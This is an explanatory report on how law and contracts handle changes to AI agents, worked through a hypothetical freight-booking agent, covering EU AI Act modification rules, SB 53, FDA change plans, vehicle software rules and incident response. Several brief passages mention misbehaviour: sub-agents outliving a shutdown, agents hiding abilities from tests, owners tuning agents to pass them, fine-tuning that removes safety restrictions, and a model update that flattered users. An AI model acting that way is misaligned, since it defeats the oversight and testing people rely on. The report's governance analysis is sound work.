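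FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, a preview of the rules, sets duties that increase with the type of change. Routine changes need no formal notice. Providers report adaptive changes within ten business days of finishing them, and should bring in an outside assessor for transformative ones. Providers who classify changes this way still need to ask who relies on what. If the freight company classed change (c) as adaptive, the warehouse could schedule staff for 200 confirmed trucks before it heard about the change.

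Some changes are hard to measure by degree, because an agent either has a power or doesn't. If an update lets the freight agent sign annual contracts with carriers, the importer can't sensibly wait to see how often the agent makes mistakes, since one bad contract could bind the importer for a year. That update belongs on a short list of changes that always need the importer's consent, however well the agent scores.

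## Thresholds for modified products and AI models in law

Lawmakers also have to decide when a changed product must be reassessed, and they can set penalties for failing to comply. Their thresholds mostly determine who has duties after a change, such as retesting the product or publishing a report about it. This is a narrower question than whether the warehouse can still rely on the word "confirmed" when it plans.

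Most of these laws do not cover the freight agent, but hypothetical versions of it that do similar work in regulated fields can help show how the laws would treat the four test changes.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Before selling such a system, the provider (roughly, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must put it through a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the high-risk requirements. These include requirements for risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

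Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system is on the market or in use, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. However many lines it edits, the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Under *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system changed in this way counts as a new AI system and needs a new conformity assessment. However, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that EU product guidance lets a company reuse tests and documents for anything the change didn't affect.

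The freight agent is probably not high-risk, because booking trucks doesn't resemble any of the examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, which include safety components in transport, exam scoring, credit scoring and tools for managing workers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also excludes AI used solely for service efficiency or automation from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

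But if the staffing agency uses a version of the agent to choose which workers to call in, based on their attendance and past reviews, that version is probably high-risk because it is used to manage workers.

CERRE discusses a case almost the same as change (a), the new model. The vendor of a tool that screens job applicants swaps the underlying model for a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE says the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update.

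Change (b), the tidied code, should pass because every output stays the same. Some doubt remains, since Recital 128 lists a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. An inspector could reasonably want evidence that editing 10,000 lines changed no outputs.

In the staffing version, change (c) would make the agent tell workers they have a shift before the warehouse has agreed to it, and cancelled shifts would rise from 2% to 5%. If the provider's system was assessed as cancelling no more than 3% of shifts, this looks like a substantial modification. If the assessment contained no such figure, it would be much harder to show that the change had affected compliance.

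### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. These changes aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to fit change (d), where the agent's notes about workers gradually influence whom it calls. The exemption would apply only if the agent's behaviour stayed within the limits the provider assessed.

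Planning matters for other changes too, because Article 3(23) covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. For example, two companies might sell identical staffing agents. One has its agent assessed with a single named model. The other's assessment covers any model that keeps cancellations below 3% on a fixed set of tests. If both switch to the same new model and it passes those tests, the first company may need a new assessment, while the second probably won't.

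CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice for providers. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it also judges its own plan for future changes. A national authority can challenge the result later, but nobody outside the company has to approve the plan first.

To catch small updates that add up, CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification, although this would cost companies more. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from that reading. The worry about discouraging improvements still seems fair.)

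### Who becomes responsible for the changed system

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system if that system remains high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the staffing agency rented the unmodified freight agent and instructed it to select workers, the agency could become a provider without editing any code.

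The law is less clear when a system's purpose changes gradually. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, while still ranking the candidates themselves. At some point this might become a high-risk use, but the assistant never had an assessed purpose to compare it with. An agent that can plan and use tools might start doing high-risk work without anyone choosing that purpose for it. CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such agents.

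The July 2026 amendments did not change the definition of substantial modification, but they clarified what happens after such a modification. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider, including by supplying enough technical documentation, describing the system's known limitations and failures, and giving access for tests. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

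The amendments also added AI models to the list of components whose suppliers need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. It could be a good place to require notice of new model versions, but the amended text doesn't mention this.

None of this applies in full yet, because the amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards companies are supposed to follow. The European Commission's *Article 96* also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and CERRE was still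 waiting for them in June.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply get a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements, unless it makes a "significant change" to the design. The amending regulation doesn't specify what counts as a unit of an agent that runs as hundreds of instances, or whether a new model changes the agent's design. The grace period gives owners a reason to leave an old agent as it is, even when an update would improve it.

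### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. These providers must keep technical documentation up to date and share information with those companies. Someone who trains such a model further might take on these duties too, so the Commission needed to say how much training triggers them.

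Its test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains how the July 2025 guidelines put a number on this. The Commission assumes a significant change if the modifier uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model:

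$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}.$$

Both quantities are in FLOP, a count of basic arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Suppose the freight company uses a model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 6.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

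so the threshold is $2.1\times10^{24}$.

The freight company now fine-tunes this model on 50,000 old bookings of 2,000 tokens each. That takes $4.2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. The company would need 2.5 billion bookings to reach the threshold in one pass through the data.

| What the freight company does | Training it carries out | Share of the original | Becomes the model's provider? |
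| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tunes on 50,000 bookings | $4.2\times10^{19}$ FLOP | 0.0007% | No |
| Continues training on 6 trillion tokens | $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP | 40% | Yes |
| Switches to another finished model | 0 | 0% | No |

The last row shows change (a). Another company trained the new model, so the freight company did no training and the ratio is zero. The ratio stays zero even if the new model chooses entirely different carriers and fails ten times as often. Changes (b), (c) and (d) also involve no training, since the agent's notes don't alter the model, so the rule gives the same result for all four changes.

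The rule sensibly does not cover swapping one finished model for another, because both models already have providers who are responsible for the documentation, and making the freight company a third provider would add little. But a registry or certifier would be mistaken to use the threshold as a general measure of whether an agent has changed.

Freshfields explains that a modifier who doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, should use a threshold of a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The model above is below the $10^{25}$ level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so its fallback threshold would be about $3.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. That is 63 times lower than the threshold based on the model's actual computation, which gives a modifier a reason to find out the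 real figure. The freight company's fine-tuning would still be about 800 times too small to reach the fallback threshold.

### The Commission's reasons, and some objections

The European Commission wanted a test that was simple for companies to apply. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. This argument concerns which models count as general-purpose, but it also applies to modifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that not every modification should create a new model, and that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* noted that many European businesses don't develop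 their own models.

One objection to a threshold based on training compute is that a little training can change a model a lot. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety restrictions by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it is presumably a worse proxy for whether a model will still refuse a dangerous request.

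*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the significance of a change as assessed case by case, but presumed if the change uses more than a third of the compute. The FAQ presents that threshold as the condition itself. A company that made a model far more dangerous with a small amount of training would have to guess which reading applied. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

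Several companies modifying a model in turn could also each stay below the threshold. If four companies each add 30% as much training as the original model received, and each counts only its own share, the added training totals 120% of the original, yet none of the four becomes the final model's provider.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the developer's further work on a model after its large initial training run, including fine-tuning, remains part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o flatter users, came before these duties began, but a similar update today would leave the model legally the same. The developer would still have to keep its documentation current, which might help the freight company,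 but the warehouse has no right to that documentation.

### "Substantially modified" in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies mainly to the developers that the EU's one-third rule leaves out. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer.

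Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they determine when a model has been modified enough to need a new report. The statute does not define "substantially modified", so each of these developers largely writes its own definition.

One developer could treat any drop in its safety scores as substantial, while another could wait for a major new capability. This flexibility lets developers include changes in behaviour that a compute threshold would miss, but it also lets them decide when their own duty applies. Outsiders can at least hold a developer to the criterion it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer.

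The freight company hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 requires nothing of it after any of the four changes. In change (a), the new model's developer may already have published a report, but it is unlikely to cover trucking, because the catastrophic risks in SB 53 involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Approving the tests before the change

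The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software more closely. A company normally needs a new FDA review if it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without another submission.

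The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI software recommends that a company describe the specific modifications it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation of testing has to include the criteria that a modified version must meet before release.

Suppose a hypothetical program looks for fractures in X-rays. Its authorised plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 90% of the fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A retrained version that finds 92% can go to hospitals straight away if it passes the other tests, but one that finds 87% can't. If the company also wants the program to read children's X-rays, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover them.

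This system handles the four test changes fairly well. Tidying the code wouldn't normally require a new submission, with or without a plan, if it demonstrably leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The plan wouldn't authorise a one-line edit that makes the program report an X-ray as clear before it has checked the whole image, and the edit would fail the release tests anyway if it caused a serious rise in missed fractures. A plan can cover learning from new cases if it specifies what may change and how the company will test the results. A new model is harder to cover because the FDA expects a plan to describe specific modifications, and a promise to install "whatever model is best next year" would probably be too vague.

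Companies often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called a predicate. If the predicate had a change control plan, the law requires them to compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise, a planned change could lower the standard for the next device, which is one route to the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

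Both the AI Act and the FDA's system allow for planned changes, but the FDA has to authorise the plan. That makes its exemption more trustworthy than one a provider has written and assessed itself, but also slower and more expensive to get. For the freight agent, a certifier could take the FDA's role and approve a list of likely updates and the tests each must pass.

### A software number that follows the approval

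UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in cars and other vehicles in the places that apply it, including the EU and Japan but not the United States. Manufacturers need approval for each type of vehicle before they can sell it, but an update can alter the braking or steering that an authority approved years earlier.

The manufacturer must have a system for managing updates, which an approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects any approved system, adds or enables functions that weren't there at approval, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely. If the update affects what was approved, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which may ask for new tests, extend the approval or require a new one.

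Regulation 156 also introduced an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, the software relevant to steering approval under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer must change the identifier when a software modification leads to an extended or new approval, but need not if the approval is unaffected.

This solves a problem with exact fingerprints. If engineers tidy 10,000 lines of steering code without changing the steering, the hash changes but the R79SWIN can stay the same. The R79SWIN does change if an edit, even to one line, alters how the steering responds and the approval has to be extended. A replacement model in a driver-assistance system would go through the same assessment. Change (d) fits less well, because Regulation 156 describes an update as a package that upgrades the software to a new version, and a car can pick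 up habits from its driver without receiving a package.

A registry of agents could copy the idea by giving each important promise its own number. The freight agent might have one number for what "confirmed" means and another for its spending limits. The warehouse would follow only the first, which would change with (c) but not with (b). As with the freight company's notices, though, someone has to recognise that an edit affects the promise. In the vehicle system, the manufacturer does this, and the authority checks the manufacturer's procedures.

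### The thresholds side by side

| Rule | What it measures | Who decides | What follows | Whom it mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, substantial modification | Effect on compliance or purpose, if unplanned | Usually the provider at first, then authorities | New assessment, possibly a new provider | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk |
| AI Act, one-third guideline | Training compute used by the modifier | The modifier, then the Commission | Provider duties for the modification | Companies using the model, and the public |
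| SB 53 | Whatever the developer counts as substantial | The developer, with enforcement by the attorney general | A public report | The public, mainly from catastrophes |
| FDA change plan | Whether the change is in the plan and passes its tests | The FDA beforehand, then the company for each change | Release without a new submission, or a new review | Patients |
| UN Regulation 156 | Effect on approved features and safe operation | The manufacturer, then the approval authority | Extended or new approval where needed, and a new software number | Vehicle users and other people on the road |

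The next table gives the likely result for each test change, using the staffing, medical and vehicle versions where the freight agent is out of scope. "Counts" means the change triggers a new assessment, review, approval or set of duties.

| Rule | (a) New model | (b) 10,000 lines tidied | (c) One harmful line | (d) Accumulated experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, staffing version | Counts if unplanned and it affects compliance | Passes | Counts if it affects compliance | Passes within limits assessed beforehand |
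| One-third guideline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| SB 53 | No duty for the freight company | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| FDA, medical version | Counts unless the plan covers it | Passes | Counts, and would probably fail review | Passes if the plan covers it |
| UN Regulation 156, vehicle version | Counts if it affects the approval | Passes | Counts if it affects the approval | Probably not an update |

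The three product rules depend on what a change does, so they can separate the tidying from the harmful line, but applying them takes a lot of work because someone has to investigate each change. The one-third guideline is much easier to apply because it requires only an estimate of training compute, but it treats all four changes the same.

### What the duties leave open

None of these rules requires the freight company to tell the warehouse about any of the four changes to the real freight agent. The agent isn't a medical device or a vehicle, it probably isn't high-risk, and the freight company hasn't done enough training to count as a model's provider.

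Bringing the agent within the AI Act might not help the warehouse much either, as a hospital example from CERRE shows. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A different vendor's system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm limits, which are looser for low-risk patients. The first vendor then makes a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the ward system's vendor validated it with the old estimates, so its alarms may now be less reliable even though the ward system itself hasn't changed.

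The ward system relies on the risk estimate much as the warehouse relies on "confirmed". CERRE thinks the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible in such cases. It also finds that the Act largely doesn't address how companies should tell one another about modifications, and sees no direct duty for a company that modifies another's system to inform the original provider.

The date of a change can be uncertain. Providers often test a new version on randomly chosen users while everyone else stays on the old one. CERRE notes that regulators could treat this either as research before release or as deployment of a modified system. If they treat it as research, some users of a high-risk system could be relying on the new version before the duty to reassess it begins.

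A party that loses money because of a change has to look to other law. The Commission states that its guidelines on general-purpose AI models don't apply to liability. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make whoever substantially modifies it liable for defects. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a warehouse that has paid idle workers would need another claim, such as a contract claim.

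The reverse can also happen. If the staffing agency gave the agent a high-risk purpose, the agency could take on a provider's full duties even though the freight company's bookings were as reliable as before and the warehouse had no reason to change its shifts.

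## Dealing with tasks, permissions and promises already in force

Suppose the warehouse complains on a Tuesday morning about missing trucks, and by 11 a.m. an engineer at the freight company has traced the problem to change (c), the early confirmation. The agent has told the warehouse to expect 200 trucks over the next ten working days. It is also partway through 30 other bookings, and it will send another early confirmation within minutes. The warehouse sets Wednesday's shifts at 4 p.m., so the company has five hours to update it in time.

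### Pause or continue

The company can act before it settles who is to blame. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) makes this point about cyberattacks, where defenders can isolate a system or revoke its access before they know who was behind the attack.

Stopping the agent altogether would prevent more misleading confirmations, but it would also halt bookings for every other customer and could leave the importer with space on a ship and no truck to reach it. Letting the agent run costs the warehouse $600 a day, because it now loses $10 on each of 20 trucks instead of gaining $20. The bookings are as good as before, so the company should hold back only the confirmations until someone has checked each one with the carrier. Stopping the agent altogether makes more sense when nobody can tell which actions are affected, or when a single action could do irreparable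 damage.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal to the sub-agents and giving each one a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

Only some parties can stop the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates ownership, which includes the power to shut an agent down, from the mandate, the agent's authority to act for someone. The importer can withdraw the mandate, after which the agent may no longer book on its behalf. Only the freight company can shut the agent down or change its code. The warehouse can do none of these things, so it can only stop relying on the confirmations or ask the carriers to confirm as well.

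### Bookings already under way

Restoring the old line of code is right for future bookings but risky for the 30 unfinished ones. Van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, explain the danger with the example of a fraud-detection agent. A tool gives a suspicious payment a score of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the agent acts on the score, engineers release a new version in which the scale runs to 100. The agent resumes with the old score and the new description of the scale. It takes 8 out of 100 to mean that the payment is barely suspicious and lets it through, and nobody notices because nothing crashes.

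Restoring the freight agent's old code could cause the same kind of mistake. Under change (c), "confirmed" means that the agent has requested a booking, but the old code takes it to mean that a carrier has accepted. If the restored agent picks up a half-finished booking with that mark, it has no reason to check with the carrier, so restoring the code doesn't correct the error.

Van Dongen and Guardiani, who write for Restate, which sells software for this purpose, recommend finishing each job on the version that started it and sending only new jobs to the latest version. This avoids misreadings, but the owner has to keep old versions available and fix security flaws in them. Here it would also leave the 30 bookings on the faulty version. As an exception, an owner can move jobs off a version with a serious bug, or cancel and restart them.

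The best option depends on how far each booking has got. Suppose 18 of the 30 haven't reached a carrier. The company can cancel and restart those at almost no cost. The other 12 have reached a carrier, so restarting one could reserve a second truck. Someone has to check with the carrier and correct the record before moving each of these bookings to the repaired version.

Approvals need similar care because an updated agent may treat an approval given under one policy as valid under another. If the importer approved a $6,000 booking because the agent had reported it as confirmed, the company should ask the importer again.

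### Suspending and renewing permissions

The agent can log in to carriers' booking systems, send email and spend up to $20,000 a month of the importer's money. Suspending all these permissions would prevent further mistakes, but the agent needs some of them to correct earlier mistakes. It is better to remove its power to make new bookings and leave its power to look up and cancel existing ones.

That works only if the permissions are separate. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues illustrate this in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. They imagine a nightclub that admits people by secret code. If you tell a friend your code, you can't shut the friend out without changing it for yourself, and the club can't tell which of you came in. The report calls this impersonation. In proper delegation,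 the friend gets a permission that you can revoke separately and that the club can trace to the friend. An importer that shared its own password with the agent would have to change it to lock the agent out. Bucci and colleagues also argue that forbidding the agent to pass on its permissions wouldn't solve the problem, because people and agents get around such bans by sharing passwords.

Withdrawing a permission also has to affect work in progress. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another firm, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent would have avoided the dispute by checking the limit again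 just before committing.

After the repair, the importer has to decide which permissions to give back. Tang and Saadé want authorisation to depend on how an agent has been behaving, so the importer might start with a lower spending limit and raise it after a month without trouble. But it shouldn't have to renew every permission after a harmless release such as change (b), because Bucci and colleagues note that users who get too many requests start clicking "OK" without thinking.

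### Telling the warehouse and undoing the damage

The freight company can meet the 4 p.m. deadline by saying at once that "confirmed" has recently meant only "requested", though it and its lawyers may prefer to wait until it has a full explanation. It can send a list of the affected trucks when it has checked them.

A list of the refused requests is worth more to the warehouse than a general warning. At the average rates, carriers have refused about 6 of the 200 requests, and another 4 trucks will fail to arrive for the usual reasons. If the warehouse calls in staff for all 200, it gains $40 on each of 190 trucks and loses $960 on each of the other 10, so it loses $2,000 overall. If it knows which 6 were refused, it loses $960 on only 4 trucks and gains $3,760 overall. With only a general warning, it is safest ignoring all 200 confirmations, which earns it nothing. Withdrawing all 200 would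 have much the same effect, even though 194 of them are now correct.

The company can't undo the wages the warehouse has already paid to idle workers. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, or sent it data, the agent's owner can't reverse this alone. The owner needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which are much slower than an agent. A carrier might accept a cancellation within a day, but a competitor that has seen the importer's prices will still know them.

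Agreements can make more actions reversible. In their work on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues suggest that two parties could agree to cancel a trade if an independent party finds that one agent had tampered with the other. A similar condition could cover unannounced changes to an agent. But businesses find it hard to plan around orders that customers may later cancel, and owners have less reason to supervise their agents if somebody else pays for the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance, for example by making the party that wants a reversal pay part of its cost.

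### Who has to keep the agent's promises

Current law generally attributes an agent's actions to a person or a firm. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. The official commentary describes such software as a tool of the person using it. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds these contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A 2024 United Nations model law attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system to take them, unless the parties have agreed on another method.

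None of these rules depends on whether the software has changed. If the freight company made a promise through its agent in January, it still has to keep that promise in June, even if the agent has a new model and a certifier would call it a different agent.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Tang and Saadé find that officials are also reluctant to let companies blame their suppliers. They cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which suggests that a large company remains responsible for harm from technology it bought from someone else.

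Attribution still leaves gaps. Tang and Saadé write that contract, tort and agency law offer only partial guidance because they depend on foreseeability, control and a stable scope of authority, all of which fit agents badly. It may also be unclear which firm an action belongs to. On Ferreira's theory, an agent acting under a mandate answers to whoever gave the mandate. Here that is the importer, although the faulty line came from the freight company. The two companies should specify in their contract which of them pays.

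The warehouse is in a weaker position because it has no contract with the freight company, so "confirmed" may not legally be a promise to it. The warehouse could argue that the company carelessly misinformed it, but courts in many countries are wary of such claims when the only loss is money.

### Whether the controller matters more than the agent

Bucci and colleagues come close to saying that it is pointless to ask whether an agent is still the same if the person or firm behind it is responsible anyway. If a driver runs into the back of your car, they argue, you want to know who was driving and have little use for the car's serial number. An agent that exists for a few seconds can never be the responsible party. Its identifier might help you block it, but a malicious owner can start another agent that behaves the same way.

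This argument is strong on the question of who should pay. The freight company keeps its name, bank account and insurance through all four test changes, and the warehouse can sue the company but not a version of the agent. Tracing responsibility doesn't require a global register either, because each party only has to know whom it delegated to. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the permission, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible and Carol holds Dave responsible.

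But the warehouse also has to decide how many workers to call in tomorrow. Liability compensates it for a failed prediction but doesn't help it make a better one next time.

Compensation does make it safer to rely on an agent. Suppose the warehouse can recover a share $s$ of the $960 that it loses on each missing truck. If a fraction $f$ of confirmed trucks fail to arrive, calling in staff pays as long as

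$$40(1-f) \;\ge\; 960\,(1-s)\,f.$$

To break even, the warehouse has to recover only about 21% of each loss at a failure rate of 5%, but 62.5% at a failure rate of 10%. So unless compensation is close to complete, the warehouse still needs to know the failure rate, and a change to the agent makes its old estimate unreliable. Full and immediate payment would cover the warehouse's losses, but it wouldn't help workers who travel to the port for a shift that doesn't exist.

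In their draft, Bucci and colleagues weaken their own case by conceding that tracking responsibility loses practically all its benefit because nobody can punish an agent, particularly a short-lived one. They also doubt that it is fair to blame someone who gave an agent an innocent instruction. Neither problem is serious in the freight company's case, because the company is easy to find and wrote the faulty line itself. Both would matter much more if a stranger had rented the agent for an afternoon.

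### One organisation, shared rules, or neither

How much of this response is possible depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers, based on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, either agreed among themselves or set by a platform. In the third, agents interact in an open environment with no common authority. The table applies Reid and colleagues' recommendations to the steps above.

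| Step | One organisation governs all | Several share rules | No common authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent | It shuts down the agent and its sub-agents | Each firm stops its own agents, and a platform can suspend or slow others | Each firm can only refuse to deal |
| Inform others | It alerts its own staff | Firms follow an agreed incident plan | Firms share warnings if they choose to |
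| Undo actions | It restores a saved state | Firms use cancellation periods and arbitration | Firms limit in advance what they could lose |
| Test the repair | It tests the whole system | Firms test their agents together | Each firm tests its own agent against hostile opponents |

The freight example contains all three tiers. The freight company governs its agent and any sub-agents. It shares rules with the importer and the carriers through contracts. It has no agreement with the warehouse, so that relationship is closest to the third tier. Reid and colleagues put freight-booking agents in the second tier, and note that the carriers' side of this business is still largely human. They also warn that firms can misjudge their tier, since a company may think it governs everything until a customer sends its own agent.

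The main difficulty in the second tier is that no firm can see the whole system. The freight company's logs show when its agent sent a confirmation, and the warehouse's logs show whether a truck came, but nobody can combine the two without an arrangement to do so. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign its own records, which commits it to their accuracy.

They also point out that two firms can give the same data field different meanings, for example "deadline" or "authorised". The same is true of "confirmed", so a shared message format alone wouldn't have caught change (c). They propose including a shared vocabulary in the agreement and having both agents restate the terms before they commit. The freight agent's restatement could include the carrier's reference number, which it can't supply until the carrier has accepted.

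Testing the repair also gets harder from one tier to the next. The freight company can test its own agent, but it doesn't have the warehouse's scheduling software or the carriers' agents. It can build imitations, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real systems behave. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend joint tests in a shared environment, and the rules would have to require these tests.

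In open environments, even a good test goes out of date. Their example is a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, and six months later has to compete with dozens for scarce slots. Its test results no longer apply, even if the agent hasn't changed. They suggest updating the tests regularly, and also comparing the agent with its own earlier behaviour, which helps an owner tell a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings. When testing a stranger's agent, one example is enough to prove that it can do something, but no number of tests proves that it can't, especially if the agent has a reason to hide the ability.

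Identity is also weakest in the open tier. No widely trusted body issues credentials to agents there, and nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn. Current systems work around this by using credentials that expire quickly, which suits agents that run for months poorly. If the freight company cancelled the faulty version's credential, a carrier it had never dealt with might keep accepting it until it expired. Reid and colleagues advise treating strangers as untrusted and capping the loss any one of them can cause.

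### Eight agents in a row

A single shipment may pass through many agents. The importer's purchasing agent might instruct the freight agent, which deals with agents belonging to a shipping line, a customs broker, a trucking firm and the port, and the results reach the warehouse's scheduling agent and the staffing agency's. If each of these eight has a 10% chance of a material change in any month, and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one changes is

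$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

A chain of fairly stable agents is more likely than not to change in any given month. For that chance to fall to 10%, each agent's monthly chance of changing would have to be about 1.3%.

The 57% figure assumes that the agents change independently, which may well be wrong. Reid and colleagues expect firms to draw on the same few model providers, often without knowing it, since nobody has to disclose this unless the shared rules require it. Suppose five of the eight agents change only when one shared model does, and that model has a 10% chance of changing. The chain then has four independent sources of change, and the figure drops to 34%. But when the shared model changes, firms that might have filled in for one another may all have the same problem.

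Not every change matters to the party at the end of a chain. If only one material change in five affects the warehouse, the chance of such a change in any given month is about 15%. Changes near the start of a chain deserve the most attention. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

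A long chain also leaves the later firms with less notice. Eight agents in a row have seven handovers between them, so if each firm takes a day to pass on a warning, a week's notice from the first firm reaches the last one on the day of the change.

### Terms for the next change

Once the immediate trouble is over, the importer can ask for a better contract. The table gives sample terms with invented figures, which a lawyer would need to adapt.

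| Term | Sample wording | Cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | "Confirmed" means that a carrier has accepted the booking and supplied a reference number. | It covers only words that somebody thought to define. |
| Notice period | The owner gives 65 hours' notice of changes to confirmations and a week's notice of a new model. Each recipient passes the notice on within four hours. | It delays improvements. |
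| Frozen version | Open bookings finish on the version that made them. The owner keeps that version available for 60 days. | The owner must maintain two versions, and a model's developer may retire one of them. |
| Right to re-test | The importer, the warehouse or their certifier may test the new version during the notice period. The owner pays if it fails. | Testers need access, and the owner may tune the agent to the test. |
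| Right to leave | If the new version fails, or the owner gave no notice, the importer may leave without penalty and take its records. | It is worth little if every rival uses the same model. |
| Emergency patches | The owner may fix a security flaw at once. It logs the fix immediately and explains it within two working days. | An owner could call an ordinary change an emergency. |

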